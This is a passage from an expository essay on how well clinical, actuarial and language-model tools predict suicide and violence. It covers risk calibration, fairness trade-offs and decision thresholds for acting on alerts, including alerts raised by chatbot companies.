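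The research was poor. Spittal's team rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias, and excluded another 48 because they reported too few figures. Newer methods have not yet clearly improved prediction. Yang (2025) used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict suicide among US veterans who had been psychiatric inpatients. Its likelihood ratio was 12.3, slightly above the pooled figure, and its PPV over 180 days was 1.6%. The model used health records, so this result doesn't show what a language model could learn from a conversation.

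### Why some reviews sound more optimistic

Corke's review is more favorable to machine learning than Spittal's, but its accuracy figures are just as discouraging. Pooled sensitivity was 44%, and the PPV in cohort studies was 2.8%, or about 34 false positives for each true positive.

Even these figures are probably too high. Corke and colleagues deliberately excluded tests on new patients, so most of the models were tested on the same people used to build them. The researchers who built the models had also searched through more than 12,000 possible risk factors and used at least 777 of them in the final versions. At a 5% significance threshold, about 600 of 12,000 useless factors would pass by chance. Some models counted being married as a risk factor, while others counted being divorced or unmarried.

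Models with more factors predicted better overall, but only because the machine-learning models used about four times as many factors as the others. Among the other models, those with two or three factors did as well as those with more. Corke's team suggests that machine learning may do better because it can account for factors that matter only in some circumstances. They also suggest that suicide may depend so much on chance events that no method can predict it well.

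Reviews with more favourable results often count different outcomes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, covered 42 studies of 1.4 million young people. For suicide attempts, the pooled AUC was 0.84 and the sensitivity was 80%, far above the 46% in Spittal's comparable studies of self-harm. But in many studies the outcome was suicidal thoughts, self-injury without suicidal intent, or a mixture of thoughts and attempts. Nine studies measured the supposed predictors and the outcome at the same time. A model can use such data to recognize a teenager who is already suicidal, which is easier than predicting who will become suicidal. Only five studies tested a model on an outside sample.

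Ehtemam, Sadeghi Esfahlani and colleagues (2024), in *Role of machine learning algorithms in suicide risk prediction*, reviewed 41 studies with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.97. One of the higher figures, 0.93, came from a study of only 159 people. It used blood tests, questionnaires and other data to distinguish depressed patients with suicidal thoughts from healthy volunteers, which doctors rarely need help to do. The review also reported accuracy of up to 94%, which means little when the outcome is so rare.

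In a Korean study included in both Ehtemam's review and Spittal's, Cho and colleagues (2020) predicted suicide from routine medical check-ups. The model had a good AUC, about 0.82 in the later part of the follow-up, but only about one person in 1,000 died by suicide, and the PPV was 0.3%.

### The case for prediction

Supporters of prediction argue that a model can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, as long as it identifies a small group with much of the risk. Simon and colleagues tested this on almost 20 million outpatient visits by three million patients in seven US health systems. They used 313 possible predictors from patients' records, including diagnoses, prescriptions, past suicide attempts and PHQ-9 answers. The 5% of visits to mental health specialists with the highest predicted risk accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths in the next 90 days.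 After these visits, 5.4% of patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide.

The model drew mostly on clinicians' earlier decisions about diagnosis and treatment. Simon and colleagues describe it as a way to combine millions of individual judgments consistently. They argue that a PPV of 5.4% for attempts compares well with accepted tools for predicting strokes and heart disease, which often count events over many years. They suggest a fuller suicide assessment when the predicted 90-day risk of an attempt is above 5%, and a safety plan (a written list of steps a person can take in a crisis) when it is above 10%.

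These results are weaker evidence than the study's size suggests. The researchers counted visits, so a death could count several times if the patient had made several visits in the previous 90 days. The 1,240 suicide deaths accounted for 3,684 visits. Corke's team warns that this gives extra weight to people who see their doctors often. The researchers also divided visits at random between building the model and testing it, so the same patient could appear in both sets, which makes the test easier than one with entirely new patients.

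Risk has been less concentrated in some other groups. Ronald Kessler and colleagues have built several models for soldiers and veterans. Among US soldiers leaving psychiatric hospitals, the 5% with the highest predicted risk accounted for about half of the suicides in the following year. Among soldiers receiving mental health care, the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk accounted for about a quarter of the suicides in the next 26 weeks. The group's 2020 model for veterans after psychiatric admission had a sensitivity of 22% at a similar threshold.

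#### Adding patients' own answers

Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, compared several sources of information about the same patients. They recruited 1,818 people who had come to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital with psychiatric problems. The treating clinician estimated each patient's chance of attempting suicide, and the patient answered questions on a tablet for about 25 minutes. The researchers also calculated a risk score from the patient's earlier health records. For attempts in the next month, the results were:

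| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 |
| Health records | 0.71 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 |
| Patient's answers and health records | 0.77 |
| All three | 0.78 |

The clinician's assessment added almost nothing to the prediction once the researchers had the patient's answers and records. A 20-question version of the questionnaire, combined with the records, predicted suicide attempts in the next month as well as the full version did. Some patients may have reported things on the tablet they would not tell a clinician.

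The highest-scoring 29% of patients made 65% of the attempts, and 31% of these patients attempted suicide within a month. Nock and colleagues consider these figures good enough to guide treatment. The 31% PPV is far higher than in Simon's study, mainly because attempts were so common in this group. About 13% of all the patients made one within a month. The likelihood ratio at that threshold was only about 2.8.

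Other reasons for caution are that the study took place at one hospital and only 61% of patients completed the one-month survey. The clinicians also had to estimate the risk of an attempt if the patient received no treatment, so treatment that worked could make a correct estimate look wrong.

#### Probabilities instead of categories

In 2019, Seena Fazel and colleagues published the Oxford Mental Illness and Suicide tool (OxMIS), which uses 17 facts about a patient to estimate their chance of suicide within a year. It is for people with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or disorders related to schizophrenia. The tool gives a percentage instead of a "low" or "high" label. This partly answers NICE's objection to categories, because staff can see that a patient at 0.9% has almost the same risk as one at 1.1%.

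Reporting risk as a percentage does not make the prediction more accurate. In a test on 16,387 Swedish patients, of whom 139 died by suicide, OxMIS had an AUC of 0.71. If staff had acted on every estimate above 1%, they would have identified 55% of the people who died by suicide but also flagged 25% of those who did not. About 2% of the people flagged would have died by suicide (the PPV). Staff still have to decide what probability is high enough to act on.

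#### REACH VET

The US Veterans Health Administration began using a prediction model across its hospitals in 2017, in a programme called REACH VET. Each month the model identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator informs each patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and gets in touch to offer help. Clinicians had already marked only about a fifth of the patients in this top group as high-risk.

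McCarthy and colleagues (2021) compared these veterans with others just below the cut-off and with similar groups from before the programme. Veterans in the programme attended more appointments and were more likely to have a new safety plan. They had fewer psychiatric admissions, emergency visits and recorded suicide attempts. The researchers found no clear effect on deaths by suicide.

This is better evidence than an AUC because it shows what happened to patients after staff used the predictions. But the veterans were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. Suicide is also rare enough that the evaluation could easily have missed a modest effect on deaths. Because the programme selects only one patient in 1,000, it can't reach most of the veterans who will die by suicide.

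### What the critics reply

Spittal and colleagues argue that if expensive services were concentrated on people with high scores, most of those people would never have attempted suicide, and many people who would attempt it would have lower scores. Corke and colleagues add that a prediction is useful only if it changes what staff should do. If a treatment is cheap and harmless, staff have little reason to withhold it from patients with low scores, many of whom may later die by suicide.

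Nock's team agrees that hospitals don't need a model to ration cheap treatments such as safety planning and follow-up calls, because even the lowest-scoring patients in their study had enough risk to make these worthwhile. They argue for using prediction to allocate treatments that a hospital can't give to everyone, such as a psychiatric bed or intensive case management.

Clinicians who refuse to use a score still have to choose who gets those treatments. If a ward has one free bed and three patients who might need it, a clinician will probably decide by unaided judgment, which predicted poorly in both Nock's and Bentley's emergency department studies. The critics show that a score should not exclude anyone from basic care, but they don't show that clinicians would choose better without one. A risk score also can't determine whether a patient would benefit from the bed. A high-risk patient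 may be safer at home with a relative, while a lower-risk patient may have nowhere safe to go.

### Why many deaths come from the low-risk group

About 17 people die by suicide every day in the UK, and five of them are in contact with mental health services. According to NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. The guidance calls this the "low-risk paradox" and treats it as proof that risk ratings don't work.

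The figure alone doesn't prove that. If staff rated 95% of all their patients as low or no risk, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths. Those patients would be almost five times as likely to die by suicide as the rest, so the ratings would be informative. If staff rated only 80% that way, the ratings would be worthless. *Doctors, suicide and mental illness* has the same problem. It reports that a British treatment service for doctors had rated 16 of the 21 doctors who died by suicide as low-risk, but we can conclude little from that without knowing what share of all its patients it rated low-risk.

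A large group with a small risk can easily produce more deaths than a small group with a large one. Simon's results for visits to mental health specialists show how this happens with a fairly good model:

| Predicted risk | Share of visits | Suicide within 90 days | Share of all suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1% | 0.62% | 23% |
| Next highest | 4% | 0.17% | 25% |
| Middle | 20% | about 0.04% | 32% |
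| Lowest | 75% | about 0.007% | 19% |

The risk after a visit in the top 1% was about 90 times the risk after one in the bottom 75%. Yet the bottom 75% accounted for almost as many deaths as the top 1%, and more than half of all deaths followed visits outside the top 5%.

Prediction is harder still because, according to NHS England, suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and many people who act on them had no plan shortly beforehand. A patient who truthfully reports no suicidal thoughts on Monday may become suicidal after losing a job or a partner on Wednesday. Other patients hide suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear of being sent to hospital. Successful treatment can also distort the figures, because it prevents some deaths in the high-risk group and so raises the share of deaths in the low-risk group.

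### Offering an assessment to everyone

NICE instead recommends offering help without first sorting patients by risk. *Quality statement 3* says mental health professionals should offer a psychosocial assessment to people after an episode of self-harm. The assessment covers a person's strengths, vulnerabilities and needs, and why they harmed themselves. Health services have to provide enough trained staff to do these assessments.

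NHS England describes the process with an invented patient called Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed and hasn't ruled out another attempt. He is more likely to act on his suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden. His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business help keep him safe. A practitioner works this out with Jamil instead of filling in a checklist, and together they write a safety plan. It lists his warning signs, what he can do by himself, people he can be with or ask for help, and professional services to call. It also includes ways to make his surroundings safer, such as having someone else look after his medication.

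A risk score could put Jamil in the top 5% without pointing staff to any of this. The assessment identifies something staff can change, and a patient with a low score would get one too. Spittal and colleagues recommend the same approach for people treated in hospital for self-harm, followed by treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, that reduce repeat self-harm across this group.

Staff using this approach must still predict whether someone needs urgent protection, and NHS England allows them to break confidentiality or arrange hospital admission when there is an immediate risk to life. It tells them to say something like "I'm very concerned about their safety today" instead of using labels such as "high risk". The statement is more useful to a colleague because it gives a time frame, but it is still a clinical forecast, and nobody has shown that it is more accurate than the ratings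 it replaces.

When NICE recommends assessing everyone, it means everyone in a group that is already at high risk. About 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm need hospital treatment for it again within a year, so assessing each of them is a reasonable use of a professional's time. A chatbot company could show all its users a crisis-line number, but it could not give each of them an hour with a mental health nurse.

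The evidence that these assessments prevent self-harm is also limited. Oxford Health's *Psychosocial assessment following self-harm* (2022), a guide for clinicians, says only that they "may be associated with" less repeated self-harm. Patients who stay in hospital long enough to be assessed may differ from those who leave early, which could explain some of the association. The guide also says that the assessment may be the only contact some patients ever have with mental health services.

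## Calibration: whether a stated risk matches what happens

A hospital that reserves beds for patients above a certain risk needs a percentage for each patient, and that percentage has to be right. It doesn't need one to offer an assessment to every patient who has harmed themselves. Researchers seldom check calibration. Only one of the 50 studies of forensic patients that Ogonah's team reviewed reported it.

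### How researchers test calibration

The simplest test compares the average forecast with the share of people who had the outcome. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call this mean calibration. A tool can pass this test even if its forecasts are much too high for half the patients and much too low for the rest.

A calibration plot shows such errors. To make one, a researcher sorts patients by forecast, divides them into ten equal groups, and plots each group's average forecast against the share who had the outcome (*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*). Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal, and forecasts that are too high lie below it. In *Predicting suicidality in people living with HIV in Uganda*, forecasts up to 40% were close to the diagonal, those between 40% and 70% were too high, and those above 70%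 were erratic, perhaps because few patients had forecasts that high.

Two numbers summarize the plot. Researchers fit the equation

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the forecast.

The slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, which is typical of a model that has learned chance patterns in its original sample. The intercept, a, should be 0, and a negative intercept usually means the forecasts are too high overall.

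The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A patient with a forecast of 20% adds 0.64 to the total if they become violent and 0.04 if they don't. Lower scores are better, but scores tend to be low for rare outcomes. A Quebec suicide model in *Predicting the Population Risk of Suicide Using Routinely Collected Health Administrative Data* had a Brier score of 0.01. If 1% of a group has the outcome, forecasting 1% for everyone also scores about 0.01.

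Van Calster's team suggests that a precise calibration plot needs at least 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it. They advise against the popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which gives a p-value but doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low, or by how much. The test also often misses calibration errors when the sample is small.

### Two models that rank patients identically

Suppose two models sort the same 1,000 patients into the same three groups, but every forecast from model B is five times the forecast from model A.

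| Group | Patients | Forecast from A | Forecast from B | Patients who become violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 2% | 10% | 12 |
| Middle | 300 | 6% | 30% | 18 |
| High | 100 | 16% | 80% | 16 |

Both models have an AUC of 0.71 because they rank the patients in the same order. Model A's forecasts add up to 46 violent patients, the correct number, while model B's add up to 230. The Brier score is 0.042 for A and 0.104 for B. A forecast of 4.6% for every patient would score 0.044, so by this measure B is much worse than no model and A is only slightly better.

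If the hospital kept every patient with a stated risk of at least 15%, it would keep 100 patients under model A, 16 of whom would otherwise become violent. Under model B it would keep 400, 34 of whom would otherwise become violent.

A slightly higher AUC doesn't make up for poor calibration. Van Calster and colleagues compare two tools for predicting heart disease over ten years in British patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At a risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

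### The VRAG-R in Alberta

The VRAG-R, a well-known violence instrument and a newer version of the VRAG, has made an error almost as large as model B's. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* (Wirove, Olver and Haag, 2022) tested it on people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. The VRAG-R still has 12 items and nine bins, but a diagnosis of schizophrenia no longer lowers the score.

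The instrument ranked people reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.71 for violence over five years. But its published rates implied that 26.5% would be violent again in that time, and only 5.4% (22 of 405) were convicted of a new violent offence. The team put the overestimate at 4.6 times. (Dividing the two percentages gives 4.9, because the team based its expected total on fewer people.) Combining the nine bins into three shows that the forecasts were too high at every level:

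| VRAG-R bins | People | Expected to be violent | Convicted of violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 204 | 22 (11%) | 6 (3%) |
| 4 to 6 | 123 | 33 (27%) | 6 (5%) |
| 7 to 9 | 78 | 48 (62%) | 10 (13%) |

The published rate for the top bin was 80%. A review board relying on that rate would expect five or six of the 27 people in the bin to avoid a new conviction for violence, but 22 did.

The Alberta group's lower average scores than the original sample can't explain the gap, because the table compares people in the same bins. Part of the gap may arise because the published rates include charges and returns to hospital for violent acts, while the Alberta study counted only convictions. Supervision and treatment after discharge may also have prevented some violence. But the 80% figure was also too high in an earlier study of treated sexual offenders, who had higher scores than the original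 sample. In that study, 54% of those in the top bin were violent within five years.

### Why tools drift, and what recalibration repairs

A tool's percentages depend on the base rate in the group its developers studied. If a score has the same likelihood ratio in a new group, Bayes' rule shows how to adjust the forecast:

new odds = stated odds × (base-rate odds in the new group / base-rate odds in the original group)

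The VRAG's original sample had a base rate of 31%, compared with 18% in Zurich. Correcting for this difference multiplies the published odds by about 0.49, which lowers the predicted risk for Martin's bin from 35% to 21% and for the second-highest bin from 76% to 61%. The observed rates in Zurich were 15% and 50%, so the difference in base rates accounts for more than half, but not all, of the error in each bin.

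A difference in base rates doesn't always predict the direction of the error. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing blocked heart arteries, built on patients of whom 31% had the disease. When doctors in Innsbruck tested it on a group in which 44% had the disease, the model overestimated their risk, although the higher rate might have been expected to make it underestimate. Its forecasts were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. Forecasts can also go wrong because hospitals measure things differently or treatment changes over time.

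The simplest way to correct a tool's calibration is to multiply everyone's odds by the same factor, chosen so that the average predicted risk matches the observed rate. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* calls this recalibration-in-the-large. Patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. A dangerous patient and a harmless one who had the same score before the correction will still have the same score after it.

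This repair isn't enough for model B. It would change the three forecasts from 10%, 30% and 80% to about 1%, 4% and 28%. The average would be right, but the highest forecast would still be well above the true 16%. Correcting the slope as well would give about 2%, 5% and 17%.

Wirove and colleagues fitted a new formula to the Alberta data, which gives the five-year risk of violence as

1 / (1 + e^(2.856 − 0.040 × score)).

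A score of 32, which is in the top bin, gives 17% instead of 80%. The team suggests using these results as local norms. The results are probably much more accurate for this population, but they rest on only 22 violent people and still need testing on new patients.

*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* reports a calibration test of a model for suicide attempts, run on a medical centre's live records. The model was miscalibrated in the first five months. The researchers used the data from those months to correct it, and in the next five months the test no longer detected a significant error.

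### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

A tool can also be calibrated for patients overall but not for each sex or race. Recalibrating it for each group would fix that but would usually leave the groups with different error rates.

This conflict became well known through COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims were correct.

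A hypothetical tool rates everyone's risk as either 60% or 10%, and both figures are correct in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of violence | 40% | 20% |
| People given a 60% risk | 600 | 200 |
| Violent people among them | 360 | 120 |
| People given a 10% risk | 400 | 800 |
| Violent people among them | 40 | 80 |
| Sensitivity, if 60% is a flag | 90% | 60% |
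| Non-violent people flagged | 40% | 10% |

A harmless person in group 1 is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group 2. Chouldechova's equation shows why:

share of harmless people flagged = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity,

where p is the base rate. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't also have the same sensitivity and the same share of harmless people flagged. If the tool instead flagged 60% of violent people and 10% of harmless people in both groups, a flag would mean an 80% risk in group 1 and a 60% risk in group 2.

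Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores at any number of levels. They wanted a score to be calibrated in each group. They also wanted violent people to have the same average score in both groups, and harmless people to have the same average score in both groups. Call these averages y and x. In a calibrated group, the average score of all its members must equal the base rate, so

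p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y).

If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, this can hold for both groups only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly. The result applies to human forecasters as well as algorithms.

In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so some conflict between calibration and equal error rates was unavoidable. However, the data recorded only reoffending known to the authorities, so differences in policing could explain part of the gap. Even a score perfectly calibrated to arrests can overestimate or underestimate how often people in each group commit crimes.

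We can't decide mathematically which kind of fairness matters more, because that depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to detention, the harmless people in group 1 have the stronger complaint. If it leads to help, the violent people in group 2 lose out, because the tool misses 40% of them. The same would be true of people at risk of suicide if the tool predicted suicide instead.

#### Evidence from suicide and violence models

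Base rates differ between groups in suicide research. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 0.55% of Black adolescents and 0.37% of White adolescents attempted suicide. The model ranked adolescents by risk about equally well within each group, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.82, but similar AUCs don't remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

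Some models also perform worse for particular groups. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide* (Coley, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) concluded that its models might benefit Black and American Indian or Alaska Native patients less, and harm them more, than White, Hispanic and Asian patients. By contrast, *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* found similar error rates and calibration plots for Black and White patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids.

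Often there are too few cases to tell. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, sensitivity for Black patients was sometimes zero, but one of the test sets contained only one Black patient who had attempted suicide. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* notes that an earlier validation of one of the models it tested reported no American Indian or Alaska Native patients. In the Alberta study, none of the 59 women followed for five years was convicted of violence, so the researchers could not test the VRAG-R on women separately.

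### Risks stated by language models

A language model will readily give a percentage when asked. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, had 17 models predict facts about people from US census data. The models' probabilities were useful for ranking people but badly calibrated, and models tuned to follow instructions were overconfident. Calibration improved when the researchers asked the model to state a probability instead of calculating it from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found the same good ranking and poor calibration on a wider set of tasks.

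Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on mental-health data in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*. They gave language models each student's age, sex and scores on several psychological questionnaires, and had them state the probability that the student would screen positive on a separate depression questionnaire. They compared the best language models with two conventional models, XGBoost and logistic regression, on 2,258 third-year students, 27.9% of whom screened positive.

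| Model | AUC | Intercept (ideal 0) | Slope (ideal 1) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.835 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.808 | −0.71 | 0.86 | 0.160 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.820 | −0.93 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Logistic regression | 0.832 | −1.20 | 0.93 | 0.179 |

A forecast of 27.9% for every student would have a Brier score of 0.201, so all four models were informative. But both language models overestimated risk. When Gemini gave a student a 50% chance of screening positive, the true chance was about 28%. Logistic regression did even worse, probably because the researchers had trained it to give both outcomes equal weight. XGBoost underestimated risk, as one would expect of a model built on first-year students, of whom only 16.3% screened positive.

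Changing the prompt affected models differently. In a test on second-year students, Gemini with a basic prompt had an AUC of 0.81 and a Brier score of 0.294, much worse than the 0.184 from predicting the base rate for everyone. With more detailed instructions and four worked examples, its AUC rose only to 0.83, but its Brier score fell to 0.167. With detailed instructions and two worked examples, Claude Haiku 4.5's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.82, but its Brier score barely changed, from 0.173 to 0.178, because its calibration got worse. A company that rewrites its prompt therefore needs to retest both ranking and calibration, even if the model is the same.

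The predictions also varied when the input stayed the same. The researchers asked about each third-year student ten times, and GPT-5.4-mini's predictions switched between positive and negative for 23.6% of the students, compared with 1.5% for Gemini's. GPT-5.4-mini therefore did not count as an actuarial method here. Most of the changes involved students whose predicted risk was fairly close to 50%, the threshold for a positive prediction.

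These small models predicted a questionnaire result, not a future suicide attempt. Larger models may do better at some parts of the task. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models explain a given likelihood in words, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for calibration while most of the others did poorly. But explaining a likelihood the model has been given is much easier than estimating a person's risk.

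*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini gave risk levels instead of percentages for veterans' cases. Taken together, the chatbots rated the most urgent cases lower than clinicians did and the least urgent ones higher. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. These models are old, and because the study compared them only with clinicians' ratings, it can't show whose ratings were closer to what later happened.

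### When nobody learns what happened

A company that runs a chatbot usually can't do better than that. If a flagged user stops writing, the company doesn't know whether they recovered, died or switched to another chatbot. It can ask clinicians to read the conversations, but their agreement with the software doesn't measure how well its stated risks match outcomes.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with four trained counsellors on 100 conversations from a German crisis service for young people. The model and the counsellors rated 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness and previous attempts, and the total score placed each conversation in one of four risk levels. The scale measures the presence of risk factors, not the probability of suicide. The researchers chose 25 conversations from each level,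 so the share rated "very high" risk can't be used to estimate how common that risk is among the service's users.

Simulated users can't be used to check calibration either, because they have no later outcomes to compare with a forecast. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a prompt set each simulated user's level of risk, and clinicians' ratings matched that level 71.6% of the time. When they differed, the clinicians usually gave a lower rating. These results can show whether clinicians recognize the level of risk that the prompt was meant to produce.

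If a company flagged 1,000 users and clinicians agreed with every flag, 10 or 100 of those users might still attempt suicide in the next month. The company could not determine whether the right forecast is 1% or 10% by collecting more clinicians' ratings.

A company can still use clinicians' ratings to test a narrower claim, that a message expresses suicidal intent. If its software puts the probability at 70%, the company can check whether clinicians find such intent in about 70% of messages with similar scores. It can also test forecasts of what users later do on its own platform. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) did this with users, 12.1% of whom later showed the predicted behaviour. Its models ranked users well but overestimated the probability of this behaviour, which was online activity rather than harm.

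#### What linked outcome data would require

To test whether its forecasts of suicide or violence are calibrated, a company would have to link them to death registers, hospital records or court records. It would need enough identifying information to match each account to a person, and a legal basis for using that information. Many users may not have given their real names, and those who agree to the matching may differ from those who refuse.

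The company would also have to save each forecast when the software makes it, with the date and the model and prompt versions. The follow-up must include some users whom the software did not flag, because otherwise nobody can check the low forecasts or count the people the software missed. The outcome must also be specific. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* applied an earlier method to its own data and found an AUC of 0.74 for a broader combined outcome, but only 0.67 for suicides recorded in the national death index.

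Van Calster's team suggests 200 deaths for a calibration plot. If 0.5% of flagged users died by suicide within a year, the company would have to follow 40,000 of them to reach that number. Among users with the general population's suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, it would have to follow about 1.4 million. Separate plots for different groups would require 200 deaths in each group. By the end of the year, the company might well have replaced the model it was testing.

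Successful help would also complicate the results, because it makes correct forecasts look too high. Researchers would need to record what help each user received, and ideally compare that user with similar users who received something different.

A smaller study could recruit hospital patients who agree to share their chatbot conversations and medical records. Outcomes would be more common and follow-up easier, as in Nock's study, where about 13% of patients attempted suicide within a month. But a company could not apply the resulting percentages directly to its ordinary users, whose base rate is much lower. To recalibrate the percentages, it would need to know how often its own users attempt suicide.

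## Thresholds and the cost of false alarms

A company that knew a user's exact risk of suicide would still have to decide what to do about it. A 3% risk is more than enough reason to show someone a crisis-line number, but it may be too low to justify sending the police to their home. The threshold for each action depends on how much it helps when the alarm is true and how much it harms when the alarm is false.

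### The threshold rule

Let B be the net benefit of acting on someone who would otherwise have the outcome, and H the net harm of acting on someone who would have been safe. If the person's risk is p, acting gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. On average it does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + B).

The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer set it out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that B is the difference in outcome between a sick patient who is treated and the same patient left untreated, and H is the difference between a healthy patient left alone and the same patient treated. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a life to use the rule.

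Suppose a helpline message does 999 times as much good for a user who needs it as it does harm to one who doesn't, since the harm is only a moment's annoyance. The threshold for sending it is then 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%. Suppose a police visit does nine times as much good in a true case as it does harm in a false one. Its threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Both ratios are assumptions, and someone who has had armed officers at the door might choose a very different ratio for the visit.

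The rule can also be used to infer from a threshold how someone weighs missed cases against false alarms. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who orders a biopsy for prostate cancer only if the risk is above 10%. That doctor is implicitly treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

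B has to include the chance that the action works. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of the people who take it an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if a person's risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at 10% it prevents as much harm as it causes. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. In general, the threshold is the rate of equally serious harm among people treated, divided by the share of events the treatment prevents.

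The same division applies to police visits. Suppose a visit does one unit of harm to whoever receives it, and preventing an attack is worth 50 units. If visits prevent one attack in five, the threshold is 1 / (0.2 × 50), or 10%. If they prevent one in 20, it rises to 40%. If they prevent one in 100, a visit isn't worth making even to someone certain to attack.

### Weighing true alarms against false ones

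The rule applies to one person, but a company also needs to know whether a whole system of flags does more good than harm. Vickers and colleagues measure this by net benefit:

net benefit = true alarms − false alarms × (threshold / (1 − threshold))

The fraction at the end is the threshold expressed as odds. At a 10% threshold it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one true alarm. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero.

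In the earlier example of a million chatbot users, ten of them preparing serious violence, the detector raised 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. If police visited every flagged user, the net benefit at a 10% threshold would be 9 − 1,000/9, or about −102, far worse than the 0 from doing nothing. After a second review, an average of 7.2 true flags and about 50 false ones remained, for a net benefit of 7.2 − 50/9, or about 1.6.

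People who disagree about the threshold can compare the results across several of them, which is what a decision curve does:

| Threshold for a visit | False alarms that cancel out one true alarm | Net benefit, every flag | Net benefit, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 1% | 99 | −1.1 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 19 | −43.6 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 9 | −102.1 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 4 | −241.0 | −5.3 |

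Net benefit is positive whenever the PPV is higher than the threshold. The PPV was about 0.9% before review and 13% after it, so at a 10% threshold the gain is small. It disappears if more than about 65 false flags remain after review. When the reviewer in the earlier example kept mistaking realistic fiction for real plans, 145 remained, which would give a net benefit of about −9.

Pauker and Kassirer's original article had two thresholds because a doctor can also order a test before deciding on treatment. A second review of a flagged conversation is such a test. If the review keeps 80% of true flags and 5% of false ones, as assumed, and one true alarm does as much good as nine false ones do harm, the best choice depends on the user's risk. It is to do nothing below about 0.7%, to review first between 0.7% and 35%, and to send the police at once above 35%. Users flagged for violence have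 a risk of about 0.9%, so it is barely worth reviewing their conversations to decide whether to send the police.

The result is different for the helpline message. The suicide detector raised 1,350 true flags and 9,985 false ones, so at a 0.1% threshold the net benefit of showing the message to every flagged user is about 1,340. Waiting for a review would lower it to about 1,080, because the review dismisses the flags on 270 users who express suicidal intent and saves wrongly flagged users only a tiny annoyance. Showing the message to all one million users would have a net benefit of about 500, because it would slightly annoy 998,500 people who haven't expressed suicidal intent.

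### Facebook's suicide alerts

Facebook has used software to look for suicidal posts since 2017, and its reviewers can ask the emergency services to check on a user. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), the company announced that it was extending the system beyond the United States, though not to the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of health details.

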